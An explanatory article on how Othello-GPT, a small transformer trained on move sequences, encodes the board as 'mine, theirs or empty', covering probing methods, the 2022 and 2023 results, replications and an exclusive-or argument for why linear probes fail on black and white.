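# The "mine versus theirs" encoding of the board in Othello-GPT

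## Othello, the model trained on its moves, and how a probe reads a network

Othello-GPT is a small neural network that predicts the next move in the board game Othello. Its input is a list of the moves so far, without the board or the rules. Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) built it for *Emergent World Representations* to study a dispute about language models in a setting small enough to inspect. The dispute is whether a network that only learns to continue sequences picks up only surface statistics or also forms an internal model of the process behind the sequences. In Othello that process has a definite state, the position on the board, so researchers can check whether the network's internal numbers contain it. Li and colleagues could recover the board accurately only with a decoder that did some computing of its own. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations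 in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, showed that weighted sums of these numbers are enough if each square is labelled "mine", "theirs" or "empty" instead of "black", "white" or "empty".

### The game

Two players, Black and White, play Othello on an 8 by 8 board with 64 discs, each black on one side and white on the other. The game starts with two discs of each colour on the four central squares, with matching colours on a diagonal. Black moves first. To move, a player places a disc on an empty square so that an unbroken line of opposing discs, along a row, column or diagonal, lies between the new disc and another disc of the player's own colour. The World Othello Federation's *Official rules for the game Othello* call this outflanking. The player must flip every outflanked disc, even when it would be better not to.

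A player who can outflank at least one disc must move, and otherwise forfeits the turn. The game ends when neither player can move, and the player with more discs wins. The United States Othello Association's *Tournament Rules* call a square where the player may place a disc a "legal square". A game has at most 60 moves because four of the 64 squares are filled at the start.

One move can change discs far from where it is played. Suppose Black holds one corner, White holds the next six squares along the edge, and the far corner is empty. If Black plays in the far corner, the move flips all six white discs, including one six squares away, and it may also flip discs along the column and the diagonal. A disc can change colour many times in a game, so the colour on a square depends on much more than who first played there.

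The Gradient's *Do Large Language Models learn world models or just surface statistics?* gives "E3, D3, C4" as an example of the lists that Othello-GPT trains on. Li and colleagues use letters for rows and numbers for columns, and their starting position is a mirror image of the Federation's, which makes no difference to play. The disc on the central square D4 starts out black. White's reply at D3 outflanks it and turns it white, and Black's C4 turns it black again. The list doesn't name D4, and no move could, because the square was occupied before the game began.

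The hard part of tracking an Othello board is working out the colour of each disc. It is much easier to tell whether a square is occupied. Discs never leave the board, so apart from the four central squares, a square is occupied exactly when its name appears in the list of moves.

### The model

Othello-GPT is a transformer, the kind of network behind current language models, which Li and colleagues built to the GPT design. It has 8 layers, each with 8 attention heads, which bring information from earlier positions in a sequence to the current one. *From States to Dynamics* (Cao, Hindupur and Ba, 2026) gives its size as 25.3 million parameters. The vocabulary has 60 "words", one for each playable square. Each word begins training as an arbitrary vector, so nothing in the input indicates that C4 is next to B4.

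The training set held 20 million synthetic games made of random legal moves. Li and colleagues also trained a second model on about 140,000 championship games, but later researchers have mostly used the one trained on synthetic games, and the name Othello-GPT usually means that model. Because the moves are random, there is no strategy to predict, and the best possible forecast gives every legal square the same probability. Which squares are legal depends only on the board and on whose turn it is.

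The model uses the same weights to predict both players' moves. Its input lists Black's and White's moves together without marking their colour, and after each one the model has to predict the next move for whichever side is about to play. As Garg (2026) points out in *How High Is 0.6?*, the input doesn't mark passes either. If nobody has passed, an even number of moves means that Black plays next, but after a pass this rule gives the wrong player.

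The model learned the task well. On unseen games, its top prediction was illegal 0.01% of the time, against 93.29% for the same network before training. To test whether it had memorised games, Li and colleagues removed every game with one of the four possible openings from the training data, a quarter of the game tree. The retrained model's top prediction was still illegal only 0.02% of the time. Garg re-tested the released model and found that its top prediction was legal at 99.94% of positions, and at 98.67% of those just after a pass. Checking only the top prediction is a lenient test, though. Cao and colleagues added up the probability the model gives to all illegal moves and found that the total rises during the game, reaching 7.1% by move 58.

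It is not obvious how a transformer works out the board from a list of moves. A programmer would keep a board in memory and update it after each move. Nanda notes in *Actually, Othello-GPT Has A Linear Emergent World Representation* that a transformer cannot loop in this way, because it has a fixed number of layers and must use them to compute the position after every move in parallel.

### The residual stream and its directions

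For each move in the list, Othello-GPT keeps a vector of 512 numbers called the residual stream. It starts as the vector for the move just played, and every layer adds to it. In the notation of Nanda and colleagues, with $x^l$ for the stream as it enters layer $l$, a layer does two things:

$$x^{\text{mid}} = x^{l} + \sum_{h=1}^{8} \text{Att}_h(x^{l}), \qquad x^{l+1} = x^{\text{mid}} + \text{MLP}(x^{\text{mid}})$$

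First the attention heads add information from this move and earlier ones. Then a small network, the multilayer perceptron or MLP, computes something from the result and adds that too. After the last layer, one more set of weighted sums turns the 512 numbers into 60 scores, one for each playable square. Because each layer adds its results, Beckmann and Queloz (2025) suggest in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* picturing one fixed space that every layer writes into.

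A direction is a fixed vector in that space. Projecting the stream onto a direction means multiplying the two vectors entry by entry and adding up the products, which gives a single number. (Strictly, a projection needs a direction of length 1; a longer one only rescales the answer.) Take a toy stream of three numbers, $x = (2, -1, 3)$, and the direction $d = (0.6,\ 0,\ 0.8)$:

$$d \cdot x = 0.6 \times 2 + 0 \times (-1) + 0.8 \times 3 = 3.6$$

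A different position in the game might give the stream $(-3, 5, 1)$, whose projection onto $d$ is $-1.8 + 0 + 0.8 = -1.0$. If the projection is high whenever a certain square holds a black disc and low otherwise, then $d$ works as a "black disc here" direction for that square.

### Linear and nonlinear probes

A probe is a classifier trained to predict some property from a network's activations, the numbers the network produces as it runs. To train one on Othello-GPT, a researcher runs the model on many games and stores the residual stream at a chosen layer after each move. An ordinary Othello program supplies the true board. The probe learns to predict the board from the stored activations, while Othello-GPT's own weights stay fixed. The researcher then scores the probe on positions it wasn't trained on.

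A linear probe uses weighted sums alone. For one square its formula is

$$p(x) = \text{softmax}(Wx)$$

where $W$ holds three directions, one for each possible answer. Multiplying by $W$ gives three scores $z_1, z_2, z_3$, and the softmax turns them into probabilities by the rule $p_i = e^{z_i} / (e^{z_1} + e^{z_2} + e^{z_3})$. In the toy example, suppose that the "black" direction gives 3.6 and the directions for "white" and "empty" give 1.0 and 0.2. The probabilities are then about 0.90, 0.07 and 0.03, and the probe answers "black". A probe for the whole board needs 64 such triples of directions, which comes to 98,304 weights.

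A nonlinear probe has a hidden layer in between:

$$p(x) = \text{softmax}(W_1\,\text{ReLU}(W_2 x))$$

Here $W_2$ forms a set of weighted sums, the ReLU replaces the negative ones with zero, and $W_1$ takes weighted sums of the results. The ReLU lets the probe treat one projection differently depending on the value of another, which a weighted sum alone cannot do.

That extra power makes a good score harder to interpret. The moves fully determine the board, so a strong enough probe could work out the board from a residual stream that stored only the move list. In Nanda's extreme case, the probe is itself a powerful model that extracts the moves and computes the position from scratch. Its success would be evidence of what the probe can compute and would leave open whether Othello-GPT computes a board at all. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) applies the same caution to the nonlinear probes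 of 2022.

A linear probe can compute far less by itself than a nonlinear one. It can only take a weighted sum of the numbers in the residual stream, so it cannot trace a line of discs and flip them. If that sum gives the colour of D4 correctly in game after game, the stream very probably reflected the flips before the probe read it. Linear probes are also useful because attention heads and MLPs take their input from the stream through weighted sums, so later layers can directly use a property that lies along a direction.

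A linear probe's score is not conclusive on its own. The probe could detect empty squares from little more than a record of which moves have occurred. An untrained network also preserves some information about its input, so a trained network's score needs to be compared with a random network's. Finally, the model's predictions may not depend on a property that a probe can read, and testing whether they do requires intervening on the activations.

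### The 2022 puzzle

Li and colleagues trained both kinds of probe at each of the eight layers, with the labels empty, black and white. The results below are error rates in percent. For comparison, always answering "empty" is wrong about 47% of the time.

| Layer | Linear probe, untrained network | Linear probe, Othello-GPT | Nonlinear probe, untrained network | Nonlinear probe, Othello-GPT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
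| 1 | 26.7 | 21.9 | 25.5 | 11.3 |
| 2 | 27.1 | 20.5 | 25.4 | 7.5 |
| 3 | 27.6 | 20.4 | 25.5 | 4.8 |
| 4 | 28.0 | 20.6 | 25.8 | 3.4 |
| 5 | 28.3 | 21.1 | 26.0 | 2.4 |
| 6 | 28.5 | 21.6 | 26.2 | 1.8 |
| 7 | 28.7 | 22.2 | 26.2 | 1.7 |
| 8 | 28.9 | 23.1 | 26.4 | 4.6 |

The linear probe's error never falls below 20.4%, only about seven points better than on an untrained network at the same layer. The nonlinear probe's error falls to 1.7% on the trained model but stays above 25% on the untrained one. The nonlinear probe therefore can't compute the board from a random scramble of the moves, which rules out the crudest version of the worry about powerful decoders, so it must be using something that training put in the model.

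Later measurements found the linear probe slightly less accurate. Nanda and colleagues report a best accuracy of 75.0% with the same three labels (a 25% error rate), and Garg's re-test found 74.5%. Differences in how each team trained its probes and sampled positions may explain the gap from the 2022 figure. In all three cases, the linear probe misclassifies at least a fifth of the squares.

Li and colleagues also had evidence that the model uses the information the nonlinear probe detects. They picked a square and adjusted the activations step by step until the probe's output changed to a different disc there, repeating this at each layer from the fourth onwards. If the model relied on that information, its predictions should fit the altered board. Over 1,000 test positions, the predicted moves differed from the legal moves of the altered board by an average of 0.12 errors, counting both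 wrong inclusions and omissions, compared with 2.68 without the edit. The method worked just as well on boards that no legal game can reach, with 0.06 errors compared with 2.59.

The network represented the board, and that representation affected its output, but a linear probe could not accurately read which pieces were black and which were white. Li and colleagues concluded that the representation appeared to be "nonlinear in an essential way". That would have counted against the linear representation hypothesis, the claim that neural networks represent features as directions. Nanda saw another possible explanation, in which the model represented some simpler set of features as directions and the nonlinear probe's hidden layer combined them into black and white. If so, a linear probe should succeed when trained on the right labels.

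## Relabelling the board from the current player's side

The labels that worked classify each disc by whether it belongs to the player about to move, whose move Othello-GPT has to predict, rather than by its colour. A square is "mine" if it holds that player's disc, "theirs" if it holds the opponent's disc, and "empty" otherwise.

### The definition and its conventions

Let $c_s$ stand for the content of square $s$ in absolute labels, with $+1$ for black, $-1$ for white and $0$ for empty. Let $p$ be $+1$ when Black is about to move and $-1$ when White is. The player-relative label is the product

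$$r_s = p \, c_s$$

where $r_s = +1$ means "mine", $-1$ means "theirs" and $0$ means "empty". On Black's turns the two labellings agree, with "mine" in place of "black". On White's turns every occupied square changes sign. Multiplying by $p$ a second time gives back $c_s$, so anyone who knows whose turn it is can convert one labelling into the other without losing anything.

As long as nobody has passed, $p$ equals $(-1)^n$ after $n$ moves. Using this turn parity after a pass gives every occupied square the wrong label. Baldwin (2024), in *Exploring the Limits of OthelloGPT's Emergent Representations*, therefore labels each board by the player who is due to move, and warns that switching the labels on every other turn is not quite enough. Nanda avoided the problem by dropping games with passes from the first exploration of the model, and alfredclwong (2025), who repeated the work on a smaller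 board, generated only games without passes.

Papers differ in how they number the turns. Nanda and colleagues count black discs as "mine" on odd timesteps, seemingly because they number moves from zero. Timestep 1 is then White's first move, and Black plays next. If moves were numbered from one, Black would play after even timesteps. *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions* (Lee, Viégas and Wattenberg, 2026) uses the same odd-and-even rule as Nanda and colleagues and calls the first move $x_0$.

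Names and signs vary too. "Mine" and "yours", "current" and "opponent", and "the colour about to place a disc" and "the colour who just placed one" all make the same distinction. alfredclwong's code uses $+1$ for "theirs", the opposite of the sign used here. These differences don't affect a probe's accuracy. A linear probe has one direction for "mine" and one for "theirs", and swapping the names only swaps the directions. If a researcher subtracts one from the other to get a single "mine minus theirs" direction, the swap reverses its sign.

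### An opening in both labellings

The example below uses the World Othello Federation's starting position and notation, which puts the column letter before the row number. Black starts with discs on d5 and e4, and White with discs on d4 and e5. Black plays d3, which traps the white disc on d4 between d3 and d5 and flips it. White answers at c5, which traps the black disc on d5 between c5 and e5 and flips it. Each cell gives the absolute label first and the player-relative label second.

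| Square | Start (Black to move) | After d3 (White to move) | After c5 (Black to move) |
|---|---|---|---|
| c5 | empty / empty | empty / empty | white / theirs |
| d3 | empty / empty | black / theirs | black / mine |
| d4 | white / theirs | black / theirs | black / mine |
| d5 | black / mine | black / theirs | white / theirs |
| e4 | black / mine | black / theirs | black / mine |
| e5 | white / theirs | white / mine | white / theirs |

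The disc on e4 stays black through both moves, but its player-relative label changes from "mine" to "theirs" and back to "mine". The first move flips the disc on d4 from white to black, yet its label remains "theirs".

Each move passes the turn to the other player, so the discs the mover already had change from "mine" to "theirs". Opposing discs that the move did not flip change from "theirs" to "mine". A flipped disc stays "theirs" because it belonged to the mover's opponent before the move and belongs to the mover after it. The newly placed disc is also "theirs".

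When alfredclwong scored the labels separately, the probe was about five percentage points more accurate on "theirs" than on "mine". The probable reason, alfredclwong suggests, is that right after a move, the square just played and all the squares it flipped are certain to be "theirs", while no similar shortcut identifies a disc as "mine".

In the "mine versus theirs" encoding, an untouched disc changes its label every turn, so a person following a game would be unlikely to choose it. Nanda did not start with it either, but arrived at it by studying a single neuron.

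### How Nanda found the code

Nanda did the main work in about 20 hours over two and a half days. The first clue was that some attention heads attended only to moves with the same parity as the current one. After move 20, for instance, such a head would attend to moves 2, 4, 6 and so on, all made by the player who had just moved. Nanda saw the pattern but did not recognise its importance until later.

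The next step was activation patching, a way of finding which parts of a network matter for a particular output. A researcher runs the network on two nearly identical inputs, copies a single activation from the first run into the second, and checks how far the second output moves towards the first. Nanda took the first 30 moves of an arbitrary game and changed only the last, from H1 to G1, which made C1 illegal where it had been legal before. (Squares here are numbered from one, but Nanda's plots number them from zero.) Nanda then copied neuron activations one at a time from the original run into the altered one. Testing all of the roughly 16,000 neurons would have taken too long, so Nanda tested those whose activation had changed most.

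Copying neuron 1393 in layer 5 alone restored 75% of the lost score for C1. Nanda also numbers layers from zero, so this neuron is in the MLP of the sixth of the model's eight layers.

To find out what the neuron responds to, Nanda collected the 30 positions that activated it most, out of 3,000 from 50 games. The colours were inconsistent across these positions, with D2 white and E3 black in some and the reverse in others. Within a game, the neuron tended to fire on every second move, on Black's turns in some games and White's in others.

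Nanda resolved both puzzles by reversing the colours on alternate turns before averaging the boards. In all the top positions, D2 then held a disc of the player who had just moved, and E3 a disc of the player about to move. With C1 empty, this arrangement lets the player about to move outflank D2 by playing C1. It also explains the timing of the neuron's firing. Suppose D2 is white and E3 is black. On Black's turn the arrangement is present and the neuron fires. If Black then plays elsewhere without flipping D2, the two discs keep their colours, but on White's turn D2 is "mine" and E3 is "theirs", so the neuron stops firing until Black's next turn.

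A few other neurons also showed a clear pattern on the reversed boards and none on the original ones. Nanda guessed, "Maybe linear probes suck because it's turn based". If the network did not represent pieces as black or white, a probe trained across all turns would have to fit directions whose meaning reversed with every move.

Reversing the labels on alternate turns looked like a nuisance to program, so Nanda ran a quick and rather crude test that kept the labels "black", "white" and "empty" and split the data by turn. Nanda trained one linear probe only on positions with Black to play (the "odd" probe in Nanda's numbering) and another only on positions with White to play (the "even" probe). "Black" means "mine" on Black's turns and "theirs" on White's, so each label had a consistent meaning within each probe's training data. The probes read the residual stream after the seventh layer and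 were trained on four million synthetic games, excluding the first and last few moves of each, where the model behaved strangely.

Each probe was nearly perfect on its own kind of turn. This accuracy alone is not conclusive, because two separate probes have twice as many weights as one and might have found two unrelated codes. Comparing the probes gives stronger evidence. For each square, Nanda subtracted each probe's "white" direction from its "black" direction. The two differences were nearly negatives of each other, whereas they should have been the same if the model stored colour. The probe for Black's turns also worked fairly well on White's turns, without further training, once Nanda swapped its "black" and "white" answers, although it did worse in the corners. Nanda checked this on the middle moves of 100 games, about 5,000 positions.

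A single direction per square, read with opposite signs on alternate turns, was therefore nearly sufficient, and this is the player-relative code. Nanda at first thought of the two sides as the "next" and "previous" player. Chris Olah, another interpretability researcher, pointed out that "mine" and "theirs" was cleaner.

### The 2023 measurements

Nanda later remarked that it would have been tidier to train one probe for all turns and reverse the labels where necessary. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg do this in their paper. They had 3.5 million games available for training, but their linear probes converged after about 100,000 samples. They trained a separate probe for each layer, used 512 further games to decide when to stop, and measured accuracy on another 1,000. The table gives the percentage of squares that each kind of probe labelled correctly, and uses the paper's names for the points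 where the probes read the residual stream.

| Point in the network | Linear, untrained network | Linear, absolute labels | Nonlinear, absolute labels | Linear, player-relative labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $x^0$ | 37.0 | 62.2 | 63.4 | 90.9 |
| $x^1$ | 35.1 | 74.8 | 88.6 | 94.8 |
| $x^2$ | 33.9 | 74.9 | 93.3 | 97.2 |
| $x^3$ | 35.5 | 75.0 | 96.3 | 98.3 |
| $x^4$ | 34.8 | 75.0 | 97.5 | 99.0 |
| $x^5$ | 34.7 | 74.9 | 98.3 | 99.4 |
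| $x^6$ | 34.4 | 74.8 | 98.7 | 99.6 |
| $x^7$ | 34.5 | 74.4 | 98.3 | 99.5 |

The linear probe stays near 75% accuracy with absolute labels, or about 16 wrong squares per board. A linear probe with the same number of weights reaches 99.6% when the labels are player-relative, or about one wrong square in every four boards. Even if all of those errors fell on occupied squares, the probe would misjudge fewer than one disc in a hundred. The player-relative linear probe also outperforms the nonlinear probe on absolute labels at every point in the table.

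The 90.9% in the first row is too high for any probe on $x^0$, which in the paper's notation is the residual stream before the first layer. At that point the stream holds only the vector for the latest move and some information about that move's place in the list. The same paper reports that a probe there can tell empty from occupied squares only 76.8% of the time. A probe that picks the right one of three labels on 90.9% of squares must also tell empty from occupied at least that often.

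The most likely explanation is that the player-relative figures are offset by one layer from the two columns for absolute labels, so their $x^0$ is the output of the first layer. Two other papers support this. In *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers*, Hazineh, Zhang and Chiu (2023) measured player-relative accuracy after layers 1 to 8 of a model they had trained themselves, and got 90.8, 94.8, 97.1, 98.3, 99.1, 99.5, 99.5 and 99.5%. If $x^0$ means "after layer 1", these figures match each row of the table's last column to within a tenth of a point.

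In the columns for the absolute labels, by contrast, $x^0$ appears to be the bare embedding. Li and colleagues had found an error of 11.3% for the nonlinear probe after the first layer, which is an accuracy of 88.7%, and the 2023 table has 88.6% at $x^1$. The linear probe's 62.2% at $x^0$ is hardly better than the 61.8% that Nanda and colleagues got by always guessing the most common label for each square at each point in the game.

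With the table's columns realigned, the linear probe on player-relative labels is 90.9% accurate after the first layer. With absolute labels, the nonlinear probe is 88.6% accurate and the linear probe 74.8%. The player-relative probe is more accurate than both at every layer, but its lead over the nonlinear probe is never more than about 2.5 percentage points. Reading straight across the table's first row without realigning the columns would wrongly give a lead of more than 27 points.

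The figures for the untrained network, about 35%, are also oddly low. Random guessing among the three labels would score about the same, while always answering "empty" would score about 53%, and the 2022 linear probes on an untrained network scored 71% to 73%. The 35% is therefore too low to serve as the baseline for judging the 99.6%.

All these numbers are averages over whole games, but Nanda and colleagues found that the probes become less accurate towards the end. They could not tell whether the model is less able to compute the board state late in the game or does less of that computation, perhaps because it has easier ways to find legal moves when few squares are empty.

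### Replications

Several researchers have since repeated the measurement, some on the original network and some on new ones. In 2026, Lee and colleagues tested Othello-GPT again with the labels "current", "opponent" and "empty", and their linear probes again reached 99%. This confirms the earlier result for the same network, though two members of the team had also worked on the 2023 paper. A new network is a harder test, because a single training run might have produced the player-relative code by chance.

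Hazineh and colleagues trained networks on more than 20 million simulated games, with between one and eight layers and either one or eight attention heads per layer. On their full-size model, linear probes for black and white scored between 74.9% and 75.8%, while probes for the player-relative labels again scored much higher. Even a network with one layer and one head learned to pick legal moves about 95% of the time, and a linear probe could read the player-relative board from it. Probes on the first layer's output scored about the same whether the network had one, four or eight layers. Much of the encoding is evidently in place after one layer, although the one-layer networks' move predictions did not seem to depend on it.

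They also found many more attention heads like the ones that had given Nanda the first clue. In the third and fourth layers of the full-size model, nearly every head attended either to the current player's moves or to the opponent's. A one-layer network also had heads of both kinds.

Baldwin's network had the original design but was trained on 5 million games, a quarter of the original number, and chose legal moves in 99.8% of positions. Linear probes were most accurate after the sixth layer and stayed above 97% from the fifth to the eighth. These accuracies are a little lower than the other results, which may be due to the smaller training set or to the positions after passes, which Baldwin kept in and labelled according to the true player.

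The network that alfredclwong trained differs most from the original. It plays on a 6 by 6 board. It has about 6 million parameters and a residual stream of 256 numbers, half the usual width. It learned from 2 million games, and its top prediction was illegal 0.03% of the time. A linear probe with the three player-relative labels reached a peak accuracy of just over 98%.

Because empty squares are easy to recognise, alfredclwong's second post (2025) also reports accuracy on occupied squares alone, where the probe only has to identify whose disc it is. That accuracy is 99.1%. The best direction was the difference between the "theirs" and "mine" directions of the three-label probe, which surprisingly did slightly better than a new probe trained only on occupied squares. One possible reason is that empty squares carry information about their neighbours. If all but one of the squares around a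 disc are empty, nothing can have outflanked it, so it must still have its original colour.

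## Why a linear probe fails on black and white

A linear probe almost always identifies whether a disc belongs to the player to move or the opponent, but it does little better than chance at identifying whether the disc is black or white. The disc's owner and whose turn it is together determine its colour, but combining them requires multiplication, and a weighted sum cannot multiply two quantities that both vary.

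### Colour as an exclusive-or

Take one occupied square and let $m$ be $+1$ if its disc is "mine" and $-1$ if it is "theirs". (This is the player-relative label $r_s$ under a shorter name.) As before, $p$ is $+1$ on Black's turns and $-1$ on White's. Since $m = pc$ and $p^2 = 1$, the colour is

$$c = m\,p$$

and there are four cases.

| About to move | Owner of the disc | $p$ | $m$ | $c = mp$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
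| Black | mine | $+1$ | $+1$ | $+1$ (black) |
| Black | theirs | $+1$ | $-1$ | $-1$ (white) |
| White | mine | $-1$ | $+1$ | $-1$ (white) |
| White | theirs | $-1$ | $-1$ | $+1$ (black) |

Logicians call this pattern an exclusive-or, which is true when exactly one of two statements is true. Here, a disc is white when exactly one of "the disc is mine" and "Black is about to move" is true.

Suppose a probe can read both $m$ and $p$. It needs weights $a$ and $b$ and a constant $t$ that make the score $am + bp + t$ positive for every black disc and negative for every white one. The four cases then require

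$$a + b + t > 0, \qquad -a - b + t > 0$$

$$a - b + t < 0, \qquad -a + b + t < 0$$

Adding the two conditions on the upper line gives $2t > 0$, and adding the two on the lower line gives $2t < 0$. No number satisfies both, so no such weights exist. On a graph with $m$ and $p$ as axes, the four cases are the corners of a square, with black on one diagonal and white on the other, so no straight line separates the black corners from the white ones. The softmax does not help, because the probe predicts "black" over "white" when the score for black is higher, and the difference between two weighted sums is itself a weighted sum.

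This proof alone doesn't explain why the probe does as badly as a coin toss. A straight line can cut off one corner of the square and so get three of the four cases right. For example, a probe that answers "black" only for "mine" on Black's turn would classify about 75% of discs correctly if the four cases were equally common.

Training doesn't lead there, because it minimises cross-entropy rather than the number of wrong answers. Cross-entropy is a penalty that grows steeply when the probe gives the right answer a low probability. Over the four equally common cases, $c$, $cm$ and $cp$ all average zero, so the slope of the penalty is zero at $a = b = t = 0$. The penalty is a bowl-shaped function of the weights, so this point is its minimum. The linear probe with the lowest cross-entropy therefore gives each colour a probability of one half for every disc.

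### The arithmetic of the plateau

None of the Othello-GPT papers derives the 75% at which the linear probe gets stuck, but a short calculation comes close. The game starts with four discs and each move adds one, so after $n$ moves there are $4 + n$ discs on the board. Over the positions after 1 to 59 moves, where the model makes its predictions, the average is 34 discs on 64 squares, or 53%. (This ignores the few games that end early.) If a probe recognises every empty square and tosses a coin for each disc's colour, its accuracy is

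$$\frac{30}{64} + \frac{1}{2} \times \frac{34}{64} = \frac{47}{64} \approx 73.4\%$$

By the same count, 53% of squares are filled, so always answering "empty" is wrong on 53% of squares and correct on about 47%. The baseline quoted earlier had these two figures the wrong way round. Li and colleagues give the error as 52.95% in their main text and 47% in a footnote, so the main text must be right.

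The assumption about empty squares is realistic. Nanda and colleagues found that a linear probe tells empty from occupied squares with 98.9% accuracy after the first layer's attention heads, and alfredclwong found perfect accuracy at the same point on the smaller board. Even an untrained network preserves enough of the move list for a probe to make much of this distinction. Li and colleagues' linear probe was 73.3% accurate on the first layer of an untrained network, almost exactly what the calculation gives for a probe that has no information about colour.

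If each team's probe made no mistakes about which squares were empty, we can run the calculation backwards to find how often it classified a disc's colour correctly.

| Study | Best linear accuracy, absolute labels | Implied accuracy on discs |
|---|---|---|
| Garg | 74.5% | 52% |
| Nanda and colleagues | 75.0% | 53% |
| Hazineh and colleagues | 75.8% | 54% |
| Li and colleagues | 79.6% | 62% |

Three of the four are just above a coin toss. The 2022 result is clearly higher, and nobody has explained why.

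Small correlations can account for an excess of a few points, because the four cases are not quite equally common. The player who has just moved tends to own more discs. A move that flips $f$ discs gives the mover $f + 1$ more and leaves the opponent with $f$ fewer. If $d$ is the lead of whoever moved last, then

$$d_{\text{new}} = -d_{\text{old}} + 2f + 1$$

The opening move takes the disc count from 2–2 to 4–1, a lead of three for the player who moved, and a reply that flips one disc makes it 3–3. If each move flips $f$ discs, the last mover's lead averages about $f + \tfrac{1}{2}$ discs over many moves. Every move must flip at least one disc. With exactly one flip per move, a probe that always guessed the last mover's colour would be right on 52% of discs and 74.6% of all squares. With two flips per move, it would be right on 54% of discs and 75.4% of squares. This guess depends only on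 whose turn it is, so a weighted sum can produce it.

Other clues exist too. The four central discs start with fixed colours, for example, which helps early in the game.

A linear probe can learn almost nothing about colour from ownership. Since $c = m \times p$ and $m^2 = 1$, the average of $c \times m$ over all discs equals the average of $p$. That average is $-1/59$, because White is about to move in 30 of the 59 positions and Black in 29. The model gets better from layer to layer at working out who owns each disc, but this doesn't help a linear probe for colour, so the probe's accuracy stays flat.

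### Exclusive-ors that other networks do store

The proof covers only what a probe can do with $m$ and $p$. A linear probe for colour could still work on a network that computes the product of $m$ and $p$ itself and stores it along a separate direction. Othello-GPT would have room for this, since its residual stream has 512 numbers.

Language models often seem to do something similar. The online discussion *What's up with LLMs representing XORs of arbitrary features* examines experiments in which linear probes could read the exclusive-or of two unrelated features, such as whether a statement was true and whether it contained the word "banana", even though that combination has no obvious use.

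One participant suggests that such combinations arise by accident, because if a model computes feature A slightly differently when feature B is present, a probe can pick up the systematic difference. Another suggests that the early layers compute many combinations because it isn't yet determined which ones later layers will use. On this view, unused exclusive-ors should disappear from a model whose predictions are nearly perfect. Othello-GPT's predictions are very accurate, and the legal moves follow from ownership alone, but evidence from a single network can't establish which explanation is right.

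Nanda's pair of probes, one for each player's turns, gives a rough idea of how little of the product $mp$ Othello-GPT stores. Suppose that a disc contributes $m\,u + mp\,w$ to the residual stream, where $u$ is a direction for ownership and $w$ a direction for colour. On Black's turns $m = c$, so the contribution is $c\,(u + w)$. On White's turns $m = -c$, so it is $c\,(-u + w)$. If $w$ were large, the two probes' "black minus white" directions would be similar, and if $w$ were zero, they would be exact opposites. Nanda found them to be nearly opposite, which suggests that $w$ is small compared with $u$, though a probe's weights need not match the direction along which the model writes a feature.

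### What the nonlinear probe probably did

A hidden layer solves the problem with four units per square:

$$c = \tfrac{1}{2}\big[\text{ReLU}(m+p) + \text{ReLU}(-m-p) - \text{ReLU}(m-p) - \text{ReLU}(p-m)\big]$$

The ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, so the first pair of terms adds up to $|m + p|$ and the second pair subtracts $|m - p|$. For "mine" on Black's turn, $m + p = 2$ and $m - p = 0$, which gives $c = +1$. For "mine" on White's turn, $m + p = 0$ and $m - p = 2$, which gives $c = -1$. An empty square has $m = 0$, so the two absolute values cancel and $c = 0$. The formula needs no added constants, so it fits the nonlinear probe of 2022 exactly. The probe's hidden layer would only have to add and subtract the projections of the stream onto two directions, one for the square's owner and one for the turn.

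Nanda speculated that the 2022 probe worked by extracting "I am playing white" and "this square has my colour" and taking their exclusive-or. Nanda called black and white "a pathological example for linear probes".

The measured accuracies fit this account. A probe that computes colour from ownership can't be more accurate than its reading of ownership, and at every layer the nonlinear probe for colour is slightly less accurate than the linear probe for ownership. The two also improve together through most of the network.

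Garg re-tested the released model by training nonlinear probes with both sets of labels on a fairly small sample, about 4,700 positions per square. The probes reached 98.5% accuracy with player-relative labels but only 89.2% with absolute labels. An extra multiplication could explain the gap, since it would make the absolute labels harder to learn from so few examples. Other explanations are possible, but the two labellings differ only in the reversal on White's turns.

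The account also requires that the probe can read the turn from the residual stream. This is almost guaranteed at the start of the network, where the stream is just a move vector plus a place vector. There are 60 move vectors and 59 place vectors, far fewer in total than the stream's 512 dimensions. Unless training has made these vectors linearly dependent in a way that rules it out, some direction has a dot product of $+1$ with every even place vector, $-1$ with every odd place vector and $0$ with every move vector.

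The model's attention heads provide evidence that it represents the turn in a usable way. A head computes its attention to an earlier move by taking weighted sums of the stream at the current move and at the earlier one, then multiplying them. If both sums contain the turn parity, their product is positive for moves by one player and negative for moves by the other. Nanda and colleagues list five first-layer heads that attend to only one player's moves, two to "mine" and three to "yours". Hazineh and colleagues also count five in the first layer of their own network. Heads this early have little information besides the place vectors for telling the players apart.

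The most direct observation of parity comes from alfredclwong, who wrote that the place vectors in the network for the 6 by 6 board "seemed to record parity", with the vectors for nearby places more alike than those for distant ones. alfredclwong based this on looking at a grid of similarities between vectors, not on a measured accuracy. Nanda proposed averaging the place vectors for even moves and subtracting the average for odd moves to get a direction for "I am playing white", but left it for others to try. None of these studies reports a linear probe trained on turn parity after the sixth or seventh layer, where the nonlinear probe of 2022 did best.

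Cao and colleagues trained linear probes to classify illegal moves. The probes distinguish moves made out of turn, which would have been legal for the other player, from legal moves and from other violations. Knowing which discs are "mine" and which are "theirs" is enough to recognise a move made out of turn, so this result does not test whether the model encodes discs as black and white.

Nobody seems to have examined what the hidden units of the 2022 probe compute. Nanda considered doing so at the start of the project but expected it to be laborious. A fairly simple experiment could test whether the probe multiplies ownership by turn. If it does, reversing only the turn component of the residual stream should make the probe swap black and white across the whole board, while the output of a linear probe for ownership should barely change.

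### Comparing the probes with a floor

An accuracy of 75% sounds like partial success, as if the linear probe had found some of the board. Garg tests that impression by asking how well a decoder could do without access to the model. The method sets a floor, the accuracy that a decoder reaches from a simple description of the input, and a ceiling, the accuracy that the full input allows. In Othello the ceiling is exactly 1, because the moves determine the board. Garg calls the distance between the two the headroom and measures how much of it a probe recovers:

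$$U = \frac{\text{probe accuracy} - \text{floor}}{1 - \text{floor}}$$

A probe that matches the floor scores 0, a perfect probe scores 1, and a probe that does worse than the floor scores below 0.

The meaning of the score depends on the description used. Garg's most detailed description records whether anyone has played on a square, which player did, and how long ago. This amounts to the board as it would look if nobody ever flipped a disc, so any accuracy above the floor it sets should come from tracking the flips. Garg also built two less detailed descriptions to show how the result changes with the choice.

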